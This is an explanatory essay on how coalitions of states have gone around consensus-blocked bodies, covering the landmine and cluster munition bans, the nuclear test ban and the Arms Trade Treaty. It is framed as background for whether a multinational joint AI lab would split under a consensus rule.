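# Going around a blocked international body: the record of breakaway coalitions, and whether a joint AI lab would split

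## What can states do when one member blocks a decision?

Many international bodies decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes only if no member formally objects, so one state can stop what all the others want. The others can wait, weaken the text until the objector accepts it, or make the agreement somewhere else. States have gone elsewhere over landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and appeals in trade disputes, and each time some important countries stayed out.

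A joint AI lab, a proposed organisation in which several governments would build and control advanced AI together, could have the same problem. Its members would have to agree on what to build, who may use it and when to stop, and if they decided by consensus, any one of them could block a decision. Whether the rest would then leave and build a rival is harder to predict than for a treaty conference, because a lab has computers, staff and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

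### Consensus, unanimity, majority and veto

In a 2005 legal opinion, UN lawyers took consensus to mean "the absence of objection", however many or few states actively favour the text. The quotation comes from Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which argues for taking autonomous weapons out of a consensus forum. Human Rights Watch therefore has an interest in how the rule is seen, but the definition is not much disputed. In practice, the chair announces that the meeting seems ready to adopt a text, and the text passes if nobody objects. A state that dislikes the text can stay silent or put its reservations on the record without blocking it.

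Unanimity differs from consensus, at least in UN usage. UNCITRAL (2007), a note by the secretariat of the UN's trade-law commission on how UN bodies decide, describes a decision as unanimous when it is put to a vote and nobody votes against it, though some may abstain. Consensus involves no vote, so a reluctant state can let a decision through more easily because it doesn't have to go on record as a supporter. The UN lawyers whose opinions the note collects hold that the way a text is adopted does not affect its legal force.

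Under majority voting, a single member cannot block a decision. Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, and important questions need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, according to a United Nations legal opinion on the Assembly's rules. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a text can pass with the support of well under two-thirds of all members.

Each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can veto a substantive resolution, a power the elected members lack. A consensus rule gives every member something close to a veto, and some governments now call it one. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman (2026) cite Mexico as especially vocal on this point. Human Rights Watch argues that in practice strong states block consensus without much hesitation, while weaker ones hold back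 for fear of alienating allies. Ebo and Prizeman also note that other delegations can "hide behind" the one that breaks consensus, which makes the opposition look smaller than it is.

The effect of an objection depends on whether consensus is a habit or a rule. In most UN bodies it is a habit, and the UN's lawyers hold that the body must vote if even one member insists. In a few bodies consensus is the only way to decide, so a single objection blocks the decision. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works this way, as do the members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. UNCITRAL's note repeats a warning that under such arrangements any one participant can "hold the others to ransom".

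Even where the rules allow a vote, a habit of consensus can keep members from holding one. The conferences that review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty every few years may vote on matters of substance once efforts at consensus have failed and the president has allowed another 48 hours. According to Ebo and Prizeman, they have never adopted a decision that way, because most governments think an outcome without consensus would carry little political weight. Several of these conferences, including those of 2015 and 2022, have ended with no substantive outcome.

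Chairs have occasionally declared consensus despite an objection. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, the Mexican president of the meeting did so over Bolivia's express objection, to applause. DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* describes the episode and explains the problems with using this as a general method. If one objection does not count, somebody has to decide how many would, and the body is then in effect voting. If nobody sets a number, a chair will probably take an objection from the United States, Russia or China more seriously than one from Bolivia. The president of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty conference refused to override objections in this way, consistent with the prevailing practice that one formal objection is enough to block consensus.

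### Why states accept the rule

Treaty law does not require states to decide by consensus. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make treaties, an international conference adopts a treaty's text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. States that work by consensus have chosen to do so, for understandable reasons.

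One reason to require consensus is that it protects whoever expects to be outnumbered. Consensus became a standard method at the UN conference on the law of the sea in the 1970s. According to DIPublico, the larger and more influential states favoured it there as a counterweight to the combined votes of the developing countries. Other governments saw the danger and insisted on a two-thirds vote as a fallback. So the minority that the rule protects may well consist of powerful states. Consensus also changes how people negotiate. A chair who cannot outvote a delegation has to find out what it could accept, which gives the final text a better chance of reflecting more than the views of the largest bloc.

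The other reason for the consensus rule is that it keeps powerful states in the negotiations. Governments are reluctant to let others outvote them on their own security, and when the General Assembly set out the UN's disarmament bodies in 1978, it called for a single negotiating forum of limited size that worked by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman credit the same rule with bringing militarily significant states into the CCW. Supporters of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons instead negotiated under rules that allowed voting, and adopted it by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. No nuclear-armed state took part, and France objected that the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of any weapons.

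The Conference on Disarmament, however, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Ebo and Prizeman seem right to distinguish between two aims. A text with broad but incomplete support may be worth having if it is meant to set a humanitarian norm, but an agreement meant to change what nuclear-armed states do with their weapons is likely to achieve little without those states.

As a compromise, a state may also leave consensus intact but "dissociate" itself from the result, declaring that it does not regard itself as bound. Russia and Belarus did this with a UN framework on managing conventional ammunition. Russia had wanted the official report to record that there was no consensus, but after long negotiations the report stated that the working group had adopted its text "without a vote". The majority gives up very little under this approach, but it depends on the objector's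 goodwill. It works when the objector mainly wants to stay out, but not when the objector wants nobody to have the agreement.

### Blocking a new rule and blocking an existing function

A blocker is a member that uses the consensus rule or a veto to stop what most others want. It can do two kinds of damage.

A block can prevent a new rule, which leaves every state where it was. A state that wanted a ban on some weapon, for example, still has no ban. The harm may be grave, but the supporters lose nothing they already had, and they can choose when to try elsewhere.

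A member can also stop something that already works. International bodies need routine decisions, such as budgets, agendas and appointments, to keep running, and under a consensus rule one member can block any of them to apply pressure. The best-known case is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes. WTO members fill the body's seats by consensus, and the United States withheld its agreement to new appointments until too few judges remained to hear a case. The rules of world trade did not change, but members could no longer get a final ruling on them. This kind of pressure builds quickly because members keep bringing new disputes.

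Mexico has complained that vetoes over procedural questions contribute directly to the paralysis of the Conference on Disarmament, where members cannot agree on a programme of work and so never reach the substance. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that states consider requiring consensus only for substantive outcomes. This is sensible, but in a body bound by consensus, the blocking state would have to agree to the change.

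### Three ways around

Forum shifting means moving a negotiation or function from one body to another whose rules or membership favour those making the move. Scholars use "forum shopping" for the narrower practice of picking a good venue for one dispute. *From Forum Shopping to Forum Shaping* (Kranke, 2017) says that forum shifters want to move the power to decide permanently, rather than just get a better result in a single case.

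In *Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles*, a chapter first published in 2000, Braithwaite and Drahos (2020) trace forum-shifting to the United States after the Second World War. They identify three strategies: moving an agenda to another organisation, abandoning an organisation, and pursuing the same agenda in several at once. Abandonment was partly a bargaining move. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, partly to shock it into becoming more compliant and eager to win back its largest contributor. On intellectual property, the United States used two organisations in parallel, so that each competed to satisfy it.

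Weaker states have since learned to do the same. Helfer's *Regime Shifting* describes how developing countries took intellectual property issues to bodies that deal with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, whose officials and mandates were closer to their interests. This second kind of case matters most for a blocked body, because a majority is moving away from a blocker that is often stronger than any one of them. These majorities have used three routes.

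The first option is a standalone process, in which a group of states holds treaty talks outside any standing organisation and sets its own rules. Canada and its partners did this in the Ottawa Process, which produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines after CCW members had failed to agree on one. The Oslo Process on cluster munitions followed the same pattern a decade later. The organisers decide who may negotiate and how to vote, so a hostile government cannot join the talks to object. They also have to find hosts, money and drafters. The states that go ahead this way are a coalition of the willing, a term used here without any military meaning.

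Supporters of a blocked text can instead take it to a body that votes by majority. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013 at a conference that required consensus, its backers took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. This is much quicker than starting afresh and keeps the UN's name on the result, but it only works if a suitable body already exists. Kranke's main point is that states choose among forums but do not alone control which ones are available.

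The third route is a side agreement among some members of an organisation, which binds only those who join it. For example, some WTO members have set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which they send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators while the Appellate Body cannot sit. *Concept of an International Institutional Bypass* gives a general account of such arrangements, which it calls bypasses. A bypass leaves the dominant institution in place, offers an optional second path to the same function, and differs from the original in at least one feature meant to fix the problem. Members do not have to leave the organisation, and they can return to the old path if it reopens.

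States can also try to change a body from within. *Forum recasting* studies an attempt to do this at the UN's trade-law commission by pushing out private-sector participants and bringing in state officials. This does little against a determined blocker, because the blocker is a member and keeps its seat.

### What a new treaty binds, and when

Whichever route a treaty takes, it becomes law in stages. Adoption fixes the text but does not oblige any state to carry it out. By signing, a government signals that it intends to join and becomes obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after its parliament or another domestic authority has approved. The treaty enters into force when it meets a condition in its text, typically a set number of ratifications, and from then on it binds the states that have ratified it.

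These steps took about a year and a half for the landmine ban. Negotiators adopted the text in Oslo on 18 September 1997, more than 120 states signed it in Ottawa that December, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. In 2022, Human Rights Watch counted 33 states that had not joined, including China, Russia and the United States. The treaty does not bind these non-parties, however many other states have ratified it.

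When states go around a blocker, it can no longer stop the text, but it can still act as it chooses. Consensus would not have guaranteed more, since a government can let a treaty through and then never ratify it. A blocker can also keep a treaty from taking effect if the text requires its ratification. In 1996 Australia took the nuclear test-ban treaty from the Conference on Disarmament to the General Assembly, which adopted it despite India's vote against it. But the treaty can enter into force only after every state on a named list ratifies it. India is on the list and has not signed, other listed states have not ratified either, and the treaty is still not in force.

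## How did states ban landmines and cluster munitions outside the blocked forum?

### Landmines: fourteen months from invitation to signature

At a review conference that closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996, members of the CCW agreed to tighten its protocol on landmines but not to ban them, although more than 40 states already wanted a ban. The amended protocol also had a weak definition of anti-personnel mines. It covered mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) feared that governments would claim some other primary purpose for mines that were plainly anti-personnel. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes how states got from there to a full ban. It is an insider's account, as Maslen and Herby both belonged to the ICRC delegation at the final talks, and the ICRC wanted a ban.

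As the Geneva conference ended, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of pro-ban states later that year. The meeting opened in Ottawa on 3 October 1996 with 50 states as full participants and another 24, including Russia, India and Pakistan, as observers. On 5 October the participants adopted a declaration committing them to work for a ban treaty at the earliest possible date (Maresca 2009). In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, unexpectedly invited all governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign the treaty.

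The invitation surprised the attending governments. Only about 50 had publicly backed a full ban, and many people thought the amended CCW protocol was the strictest agreement states could reach at the time. But the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC president and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups, immediately endorsed the deadline. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to "pursue vigorously" a treaty banning the mines.

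Austria circulated a first draft within weeks of Axworthy's speech. It borrowed from the CCW talks and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and banned the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of anti-personnel mines. Austria revised the draft as governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997, considered how to check compliance in Bonn in April, and met again in Brussels in June. The second version dropped the word "primarily" and exempted anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tampers with it.

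The drafters extended the deadlines considerably. Austria had first proposed giving states one year to destroy stockpiles and five to clear mines. The final treaty allows four years and ten, and heavily mined countries can ask for extensions. Governments also disagreed about verification. Some wanted the elaborate checks found in arms control treaties, while others, including Norway and Switzerland, thought a clear rule was more important than inspections in a humanitarian treaty. They settled on regular reports to the UN Secretary-General and possible fact-finding missions.

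At the Brussels meeting, 97 of the 156 states that attended signed a declaration that endorsed a comprehensive ban and sent Austria's third draft to a negotiating conference in Oslo. Only states that supported the declaration could vote there, so they would control the final text. All others would be observers. Norway, as host, proposed that delegates seek consensus and decide by a two-thirds majority if they could not reach it.

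### The exceptions the United States wanted

The United States had wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, where it could have vetoed a treaty. It joined the Ottawa Process only on 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened. Leklem, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, described the move as a last-minute effort to influence the draft.

According to the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Washington, the American proposal had five parts: an exception for Korea, a waiver for "mixed" systems combining anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, an optional nine-year delay, an opt-out clause, and permission to sign with reservations. In the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), Bill Clinton explained the requests that mattered most to him. He said that some 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies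 faced a North Korean army of a million within 27 miles of Seoul, and that the mines there were in a border zone with no villages. He also objected that the treaty permitted other countries' anti-tank systems but not the American ones. This objection had some merit, because the draft did exempt anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices.

Other delegations turned him down mainly because they thought a ban with exceptions would not hold. The American text on Korea would have exempted activities in support of a UN command where an armistice was in place. Delegates discussed it at length before rejecting it. They also rejected another state's proposal to allow mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", arguing that any exception of this kind would undermine the whole treaty. The waiver for mixed systems would have kept a class of anti-personnel mines legal because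 they were packed with other weapons.

The conference was more flexible about the delay than its reputation suggests. Maslen and Herby report that delegates considered a general transition period, open to any state, but the United States did not think the wording would enable it to join early, and the others dropped the idea. So the negotiators could have weakened the treaty in this way and still not have gained the United States as a member.

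On 16 September the American delegation asked for 24 hours to find support. It found too little, and delegates approved the draft the next day, RFE/RL (1997) reported from Oslo. The talks had no consensus rule, so the United States could only join or stay out. According to an *International Herald Tribune* analysis quoted in an RFE/RL press review, campaigners "seemed more relieved" at the absence of loopholes than dismayed at losing the Americans.

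The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* reported that 89 countries formally adopted the treaty in Oslo. By the signing conference in Ottawa that December, 121 governments were ready to sign, and Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified the treaty there.

The landmine treaty's closing articles show how a coalition of willing states can protect its treaty from outsiders. The treaty takes effect after any 40 states ratify it, so no single country can block it, as India and others can with the nuclear test-ban treaty. The number was a compromise. Some states wanted more, while the ICRC pointed out that the 1949 Geneva Conventions had needed only two. The treaty allows no reservations. Some governments had also wanted no right to leave, but a party can withdraw on six months' notice. If it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends.

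### Cluster munitions: a second departure from the CCW

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode on landing and can go off later when somebody disturbs them. In the summer of 2006, Israel fired very large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon during the last days of its war with Hizbullah. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) reports that submunitions caused 215 of the 261 civilian casualties from unexploded weapons recorded there in roughly the next two years. Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, observed the negotiations to ban cluster munitions first-hand. Norway, which started the negotiations, paid for his book.

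The CCW held its next review conference that November. About 30 countries called for action on the humanitarian effects of cluster munitions, but several others opposed a negotiation, which was enough to block it under the consensus rule. The members agreed only that experts would keep discussing explosive remnants of war, with a focus on cluster munitions. On 17 November, the last day, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his country would hold its own conference.

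Forty-nine states met in Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them endorsed a declaration promising to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Britain, France and Germany, which had used or produced the weapons, were among them. The wording made it easier for them to endorse the declaration, because each could still believe its own weapons caused no unacceptable harm.

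*How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie 2008) reports that attendance then grew from 68 states in Lima in May 2007 to 138 in Vienna that December. Many of the newcomers were developing countries. Some had submunitions in their own fields, and some were not parties to the CCW. A conference in Belgrade in October 2007 brought together 22 affected countries. These governments generally cared more about the harm the weapons did than about their military use, and their participation supported the claim that the process represented more than its Western founders.

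Meanwhile, in June 2007, the United States said it would support negotiations in the CCW, though not a ban, and in November the members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" that balanced military and humanitarian considerations. To some observers this looked like a tactic to prevent defections, since states had left the CCW because it would not negotiate. Borrie doubts that the members would have agreed even to this without the rival talks. If he is right, those talks put pressure on the blocking states before any treaty existed. But the pressure did not produce agreement. In January 2008 the CCW experts' one-page working definition of a cluster munition contained 40 square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording, and more than 50 possible permutations.

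The hardest meeting of the Oslo Process was in Wellington in February 2008. A group of mostly American allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan, wanted to add their amendments to the draft immediately. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador in the chair, refused and collected their proposals in a separate document. The allies feared this would put them at a disadvantage in Dublin, where the rules would make the organisers' draft the "basic proposal" and treat everything else as an amendment if it came to a vote. They complained about the process but stayed in it, and by 23 May, the end of the first week in Dublin, 119 countries had endorsed the Wellington Declaration.

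The Dublin conference opened on 19 May 2008. Its president, the Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, told delegates that he hoped for consensus, but that they would adopt a convention by the end of the following week with or without it. On 30 May, 107 governments adopted the convention.

### How delegates settled the definition

The treaty would ban anything that counted as a cluster munition, so the definition determined which weapons each government had to give up. Before the Vienna conference, the organisers dropped the phrase about unacceptable harm from the definition. The new text covered all cluster munitions and left three spaces for exclusions. A government that wanted to keep a weapon would now have to justify excluding it.

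Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland argued that accurate and reliable cluster munitions did not cause unacceptable harm, and cited the ICRC's criticism of the weapons' inaccuracy and unreliability. The ICRC objected that it had been describing faults in almost every existing model, and had never offered a test for exemptions.

Much of the technical argument was about the M85, an Israeli-made submunition that several of these governments also held. Some versions had a mechanism meant to destroy any submunition that failed to explode on impact. Norway's defence research establishment, the aid group Norwegian People's Aid and a British weapons expert compared Norwegian test data with the findings of clearance teams in Lebanon, who were finding live M85s that should have destroyed themselves. Borrie adds that an army that fires enough submunitions will leave a dangerous number behind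 even if only a small share fail. By the end of the Vienna meeting, items without explosive submunitions had filled two of the three spaces, leaving only paragraph 2(c) open.

In Dublin, MacKay went through the remaining proposals in meetings that the ICRC and campaigners could attend. He repeatedly asked Colin King, a former British soldier and explosives consultant, whether the technical claims were sound. Delegations had proposed exempting weapons that had few submunitions, had sensors or destroyed themselves. MacKay's text combined these safeguards, exempting a weapon under 2(c) only if it held fewer than ten submunitions and each could find and strike a single target, destroy itself electronically and, if that failed, deactivate itself. Delegates later added a weight requirement.

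The result allowed the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, two artillery shells with sensor-guided submunitions. It ruled out the M85 and the M73, a helicopter-fired rocket submunition that the British delegation had fought hard to keep. Several retired British generals had called in *The Times* for Britain to give up its stocks. On the second Wednesday of the conference, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all the cluster bombs it had in service.

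A large group of mostly developing countries, notably Costa Rica, Indonesia and Lebanon, had wanted no exemption under 2(c). They accepted this one in a package that also denied the American allies a transition period. Erickson, in *Changing History?*, reads the definition as a concession that kept the principle of a comprehensive ban while appeasing some of its opponents, because states with advanced industries could build weapons that met the criteria. The criteria do address the two main dangers, wide scatter and unexploded remnants, but it surely also helped that the exempted weapons belonged to governments the organisers wanted to keep in the process.

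### What Article 21 allows

The convention forbids its parties to help anyone do what it prohibits. This worried countries that fight alongside the United States, which had stayed away from the talks. A Canadian officer in a joint operation could face prosecution at home for helping American forces that used cluster munitions.

American officials encouraged the worry in private talks with allies. Two days into the Dublin conference, Stephen Mull of the State Department also said the draft would prevent American warships from joining disaster relief with countries that ratified it, because most units carried cluster munitions. Borrie writes that the claim puzzled delegates, including some from NATO countries. They already knew they would have to settle how to handle joint operations.

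Christine Schraner Burgener, the Swiss ambassador, led these talks with fewer than 20 delegations, a much smaller group than MacKay's. By the second week they had largely settled how the treaty would treat soldiers, but not how it would treat American bases. France had none, and Germany had no legal jurisdiction over those on its soil. Britain was legally responsible for its American bases, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, and the United States probably kept cluster munitions at many of them. Britain wanted a clause allowing a party to "host" non-parties that engaged in banned activities. Many other delegations thought this would let states avoid the treaty altogether. O'Ceallaigh wrote a version without it, and Britain accepted.

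Under Article 21, parties must encourage other states to join and try to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Parties and their soldiers may still cooperate militarily and conduct operations with non-parties that might do things the convention forbids. But a party may not itself develop, make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons, or expressly request their use when it alone chooses the munitions. The Canadian officer can therefore plan an operation with American forces and remain in it if the Americans choose cluster munitions, but cannot ask for them when the choice is Canada's alone. The article does not address foreign stockpiles at bases, so that question stayed open.

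The Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaigners' umbrella group, thought the article was too loose. At a meeting with O'Ceallaigh and British and Canadian delegates on the last Wednesday, its representatives asked for a clearer ban on assistance. Canada refused any further change, and O'Ceallaigh left the text as it was.

The landmine treaty has a similar ban on assistance but no equivalent of Article 21. When ratifying it, Canada declared its own understanding that merely serving in a UN operation beside a non-party that used mines would not count as assistance. In Dublin, Canada and its allies got broader protection into the treaty itself. The United States influenced the text even though it had refused to negotiate, because governments in the coalition depended on it for their defence.

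### What the two processes had in common

Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for both bans, attributes their success to a common purpose, the possibility of voting, firm deadlines and broad participation. The organisers secured the common purpose by restricting who could take part. A state had to endorse the Brussels Declaration to vote on the landmine treaty and the Wellington Declaration to participate fully in Dublin. Governments that would not do so could observe. Full participants could still argue over definitions and dates, as Britain did throughout, but they could not use their position to dispute whether there should be a ban.

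The deadlines were short, at fourteen months from Axworthy's speech to the signing of the landmine treaty and less than two years for cluster munitions. Ministers had announced them publicly before anyone had agreed a text, so voters would be able to see if their government stalled. The short deadlines also gave opponents less time to organise.

Both conferences could decide by a two-thirds vote, but neither ever did. Just Security (2023) argues that the option alone removed the threat of a veto. The last evening of substantive talks in Dublin suggests how this worked. O'Ceallaigh had issued a complete text and refused all changes because he thought the deal would collapse if anyone reopened it. Lebanon then insisted on adding the word "strongly" to a provision on clearance help from countries that had used the weapons. The British had opposed this earlier, but London agreed within two minutes.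 O'Ceallaigh waited until Zambia, speaking for the African group, and several others had endorsed the package, then added the word as a correction. Nobody objected. Lebanon and Britain could both accept the text, and each knew it could not have stopped the treaty alone.

In each process, a small core group of governments did the work of a secretariat, hosting the meetings and drafting the text. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and Norway belonged to both groups, joined by Canada and others on landmines and by New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See on cluster munitions. In the Oslo Process, the core group took in suggestions after each conference and issued a clean new draft, instead of the bracketed text on which the CCW experts had got stuck. This was quick, but it gave the drafters a lot of power, which drew complaints in Wellington. Norway also ran a sponsorship programme, with the UN Development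 Programme's help, so that poorer states could attend.

Campaigners attended much of both negotiations. In the Oslo Process they could speak in meetings much as governments did, but they could not formally propose text or adopt the treaty. They brought survivors and weapons specialists, and put pressure on ministers at home. American officials disliked their involvement. One negotiator called the landmine talks "a free for all", and in 2008 another official complained that campaigners had been allowed to heckle delegations.

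It is harder to say how much the method contributed to the success. Human Rights Watch draws its lessons only from treaties that states concluded, and does not compare them with a standalone process that failed. Erickson puts more weight on circumstances. After the Cold War, smaller states had more room to act against the wishes of large ones, and retired officers were willing to say publicly that landmines had little military value. Some mine manufacturers also came to support the ban, since they expected to earn more from clearing mines than from selling cheap new ones. A well-run process would probably have achieved less against a weapon that armies badly wanted to keep.

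### The 2011 attempt to bring cluster munitions back

The CCW talks on cluster munitions continued after Dublin, and by 2011 they had produced a draft protocol with strong American support. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, restricted newer ones, and let states delay some of the restrictions for 12 years after ratifying. According to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, the draft had at least tacit support from most of the major producers, including China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea, though Pakistan objected to the 1980 date.

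Supporters of the protocol could point to the quantity of weapons it would cover. The United States would have had to give up more than two million. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011), Ukraine told the conference that the protocol would outlaw over 60 per cent of its 700,000 tons of cluster munitions, and India said it would affect states holding more than 85 per cent of the world's stockpile. France estimated that it would affect four to five times as much of the stockpile as the 2008 convention alone.

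Opponents thought most of this was an illusion. Armies were least likely to use the oldest weapons anyway, and American policy already met or exceeded many of the draft's requirements. The Austrian official Alexander Kmentt said that to get the oldest weapons scrapped, parties to the 2008 convention would have to give a "seal of approval for continued use" of newer types that they had banned. France, also a party to the convention, disagreed, and its ambassador compared the protocol to a limit on gas emissions, which does not make pollution up to that limit respectable.

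The ban's supporters were divided. Australia and Germany were also willing to work with the draft. Ireland's government told its parliament, the Oireachtas (2012), that it had been ready to negotiate a protocol compatible with the 2008 convention.

Norway, Mexico and Austria organised the resistance. They had tabled an alternative draft in July. When the review conference opened in November, *Strong resistance to US-led effort to permit cluster bomb use*, a post by Article 36, listed 29 states that had already declared there was no consensus. Article 36 is a British campaign group that took part in the resistance. Another of its posts, *We are all Costa Ricans today*, describes diplomats, the ICRC, UN agencies and campaigners working together in capitals and in the press, and a petition with more than half a million signatures.

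On the last afternoon, 25 November 2011, the American delegation proposed deleting the draft's references to the use of cluster munitions, to answer the complaint that the draft authorised use. After a 50-minute break, Costa Rica spoke for 50 states, including itself. It objected that the new text would not prohibit or regulate any form of use and would still permit production, and concluded that there was no consensus. The president asked whether any party opposed adoption. Honduras said it was surprised by the question, since 50 countries had just answered it, and Nigeria's observer remarked that it might sound like a call for anyone willing to oppose the United States to stand up. The president proposed deleting the decision on the protocol, and the conference agreed.

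Israel complained that the group included states outside the CCW and others that had attended none of the expert meetings, but under a consensus rule this made no legal difference. The group's size mattered politically, because no single government had to take the blame.

Supporters of the ban had left the CCW because a minority could block it, and five years later they were the minority blocking an agreement there. Poland pointed out that 50 states were not a majority and accused them of obstruction. Their position can fairly be called inconsistent, but they had given up nothing by going elsewhere, since they kept their seats in the CCW and could veto any agreement that might undercut their treaty. The United States and the other producers that stayed away from Dublin, by contrast, had no vote there. In *Cluster Bombs* (2011), Human Rights Watch celebrated the failure of what it saw as an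 attempt to weaken the ban. Groves and Bromund (2011), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, concluded in *U.N. Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that the time was not right for further negotiation.

### Strength at the price of membership

Clinton made the main objection to this method on the day he declined to join the landmine ban. He argued that the problem would remain until the countries that made the mines stopped making, selling and using them, and the major producers were not in Oslo. Mull said much the same about cluster munitions in 2008. On this view, the negotiators got a strong text because the governments that would have had to give up the most were absent. Israel added in 2011 that rejecting the weaker protocol left states outside the convention with no specific limits on cluster munitions, only the general laws of war.

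Defenders reply that the critics compare these treaties with an agreement that states could not have reached. Both times, states first tried the CCW, with the major powers present, and got a weak protocol on mines and no negotiation on cluster munitions. Maslen and Herby add that no major treaty on the laws of war has had every state's support from the start. Two of the great powers of 1899 voted against the ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand in the body, and some states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas. The vast majority of states have still observed both.

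The reply depends on stigma, the idea that a clear ban makes a weapon harder to use even for governments that never accepted it. Article 36's *Response to The Economist on cluster munitions* cited as evidence that the United States had not used anti-personnel mines since 1997. The group also expected the United States to get rid of nearly all its cluster munitions by 2018, but this expectation rested on a voluntary policy that a later administration could change. This evidence doesn't show whether non-parties have held back since then.

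How much membership these treaties gave up depends partly on whether one counts countries or weapons. Human Rights Watch notes that more than half of the countries with cluster munition stockpiles took part in the Oslo Process, along with two-thirds of the producers and users. India's figure of 85 per cent measures weapons, most of which belonged to states that stayed out. The number of countries may matter more for building a norm, but India's figure is more relevant to getting rid of the weapons.

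A weaker text does not reliably attract more members. The landmine negotiators refused the exceptions the United States wanted, while the cluster munition negotiators compromised on the definition of the banned weapons and on joint operations. In 2022, Human Rights Watch counted 164 parties to the landmine treaty and 110 to the cluster convention. The landmine treaty had an eleven-year head start, but Erickson offers another reason for the gap. Armies still saw cluster munitions as useful, and after the attacks of September 2001 powerful states were less willing to accept limits on what they could use.

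## How did a blocked Arms Trade Treaty pass in the UN General Assembly?

The Arms Trade Treaty sets common standards for transfers of conventional weapons between countries. Its supporters followed the example of the nuclear test ban when they took the blocked text to the UN General Assembly in 2013.

### The test ban: adopted in 1996, still not in force

By June 1996 the Conference on Disarmament had spent more than two years negotiating a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the most contentious question was when it should take effect. Britain, China and Russia insisted that it not take effect until it bound every state capable of testing, which meant India, Israel and Pakistan as well as the five recognised nuclear powers. India disliked the treaty because it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a deadline. It saw the condition as improper pressure to join.

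*Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes a proposal by Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chair, to let the treaty start with 75 ratifications if the required states had not all joined within five years. If a ratifying state objected, the others could decide by a two-thirds vote. Britain, China, Pakistan and Russia rejected the idea. Ramaker then listed 44 members of the Conference that had nuclear research or power reactors, and required all of them to ratify the treaty before it could start.

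In August India vetoed the text and, with Iran's support, stopped the Conference from sending the General Assembly even a procedural report on the talks. On 22 August the Belgian ambassador, in the middle of a speech of thanks, asked the Conference to issue the draft as an official document, and the president recorded the decision before anyone objected. A few hours later Australia asked the Assembly to take up the treaty, citing a 1995 resolution that had provided for it to return to the subject. Australia's proposal had 127 co-sponsors, more than two-thirds of the UN's members, so India had no prospect of amending the text. On 10 September the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

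India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Assembly that while the article on ratification remained, "this Treaty will never enter into force". It still has not. The UN disarmament office's page *History of the Treaty* lists 35 of the 44 states as having ratified. The nine missing are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India blocked the text for about three weeks, but it has been able to block the treaty's entry into force for 30 years, and each of the other eight can also block it.

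The Assembly could have voted on a different article, but the American government had decided in July that reopening the text might unravel the whole treaty, and Russia had warned that it would seek its own changes. The one late exception, a change to satisfy China on inspections, infuriated India. So the supporters took the text to New York with its worst provision intact. Moving a treaty to a body that votes removes the veto over adoption, but not any veto written into the treaty.

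### Why the United States insisted on consensus

The Arms Trade Treaty started in the Assembly. In 2006 seven governments, including Britain, Kenya and Costa Rica, sponsored a resolution to begin work on it. The resolution passed by 153 votes to 1, with the United States voting against and 24 countries abstaining.

The Obama administration reversed that position in October 2009, on condition that the negotiating conference decide by consensus. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said this would secure the widest possible support and avoid loopholes that irresponsible exporters could exploit. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports Arms Trade Treaty Process* reports that observers suggested another motive: American leaders did not want a treaty to go ahead without them, as the cluster munitions convention had. This seems the better explanation, because under a consensus rule any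 state can demand a loophole in return for its agreement.

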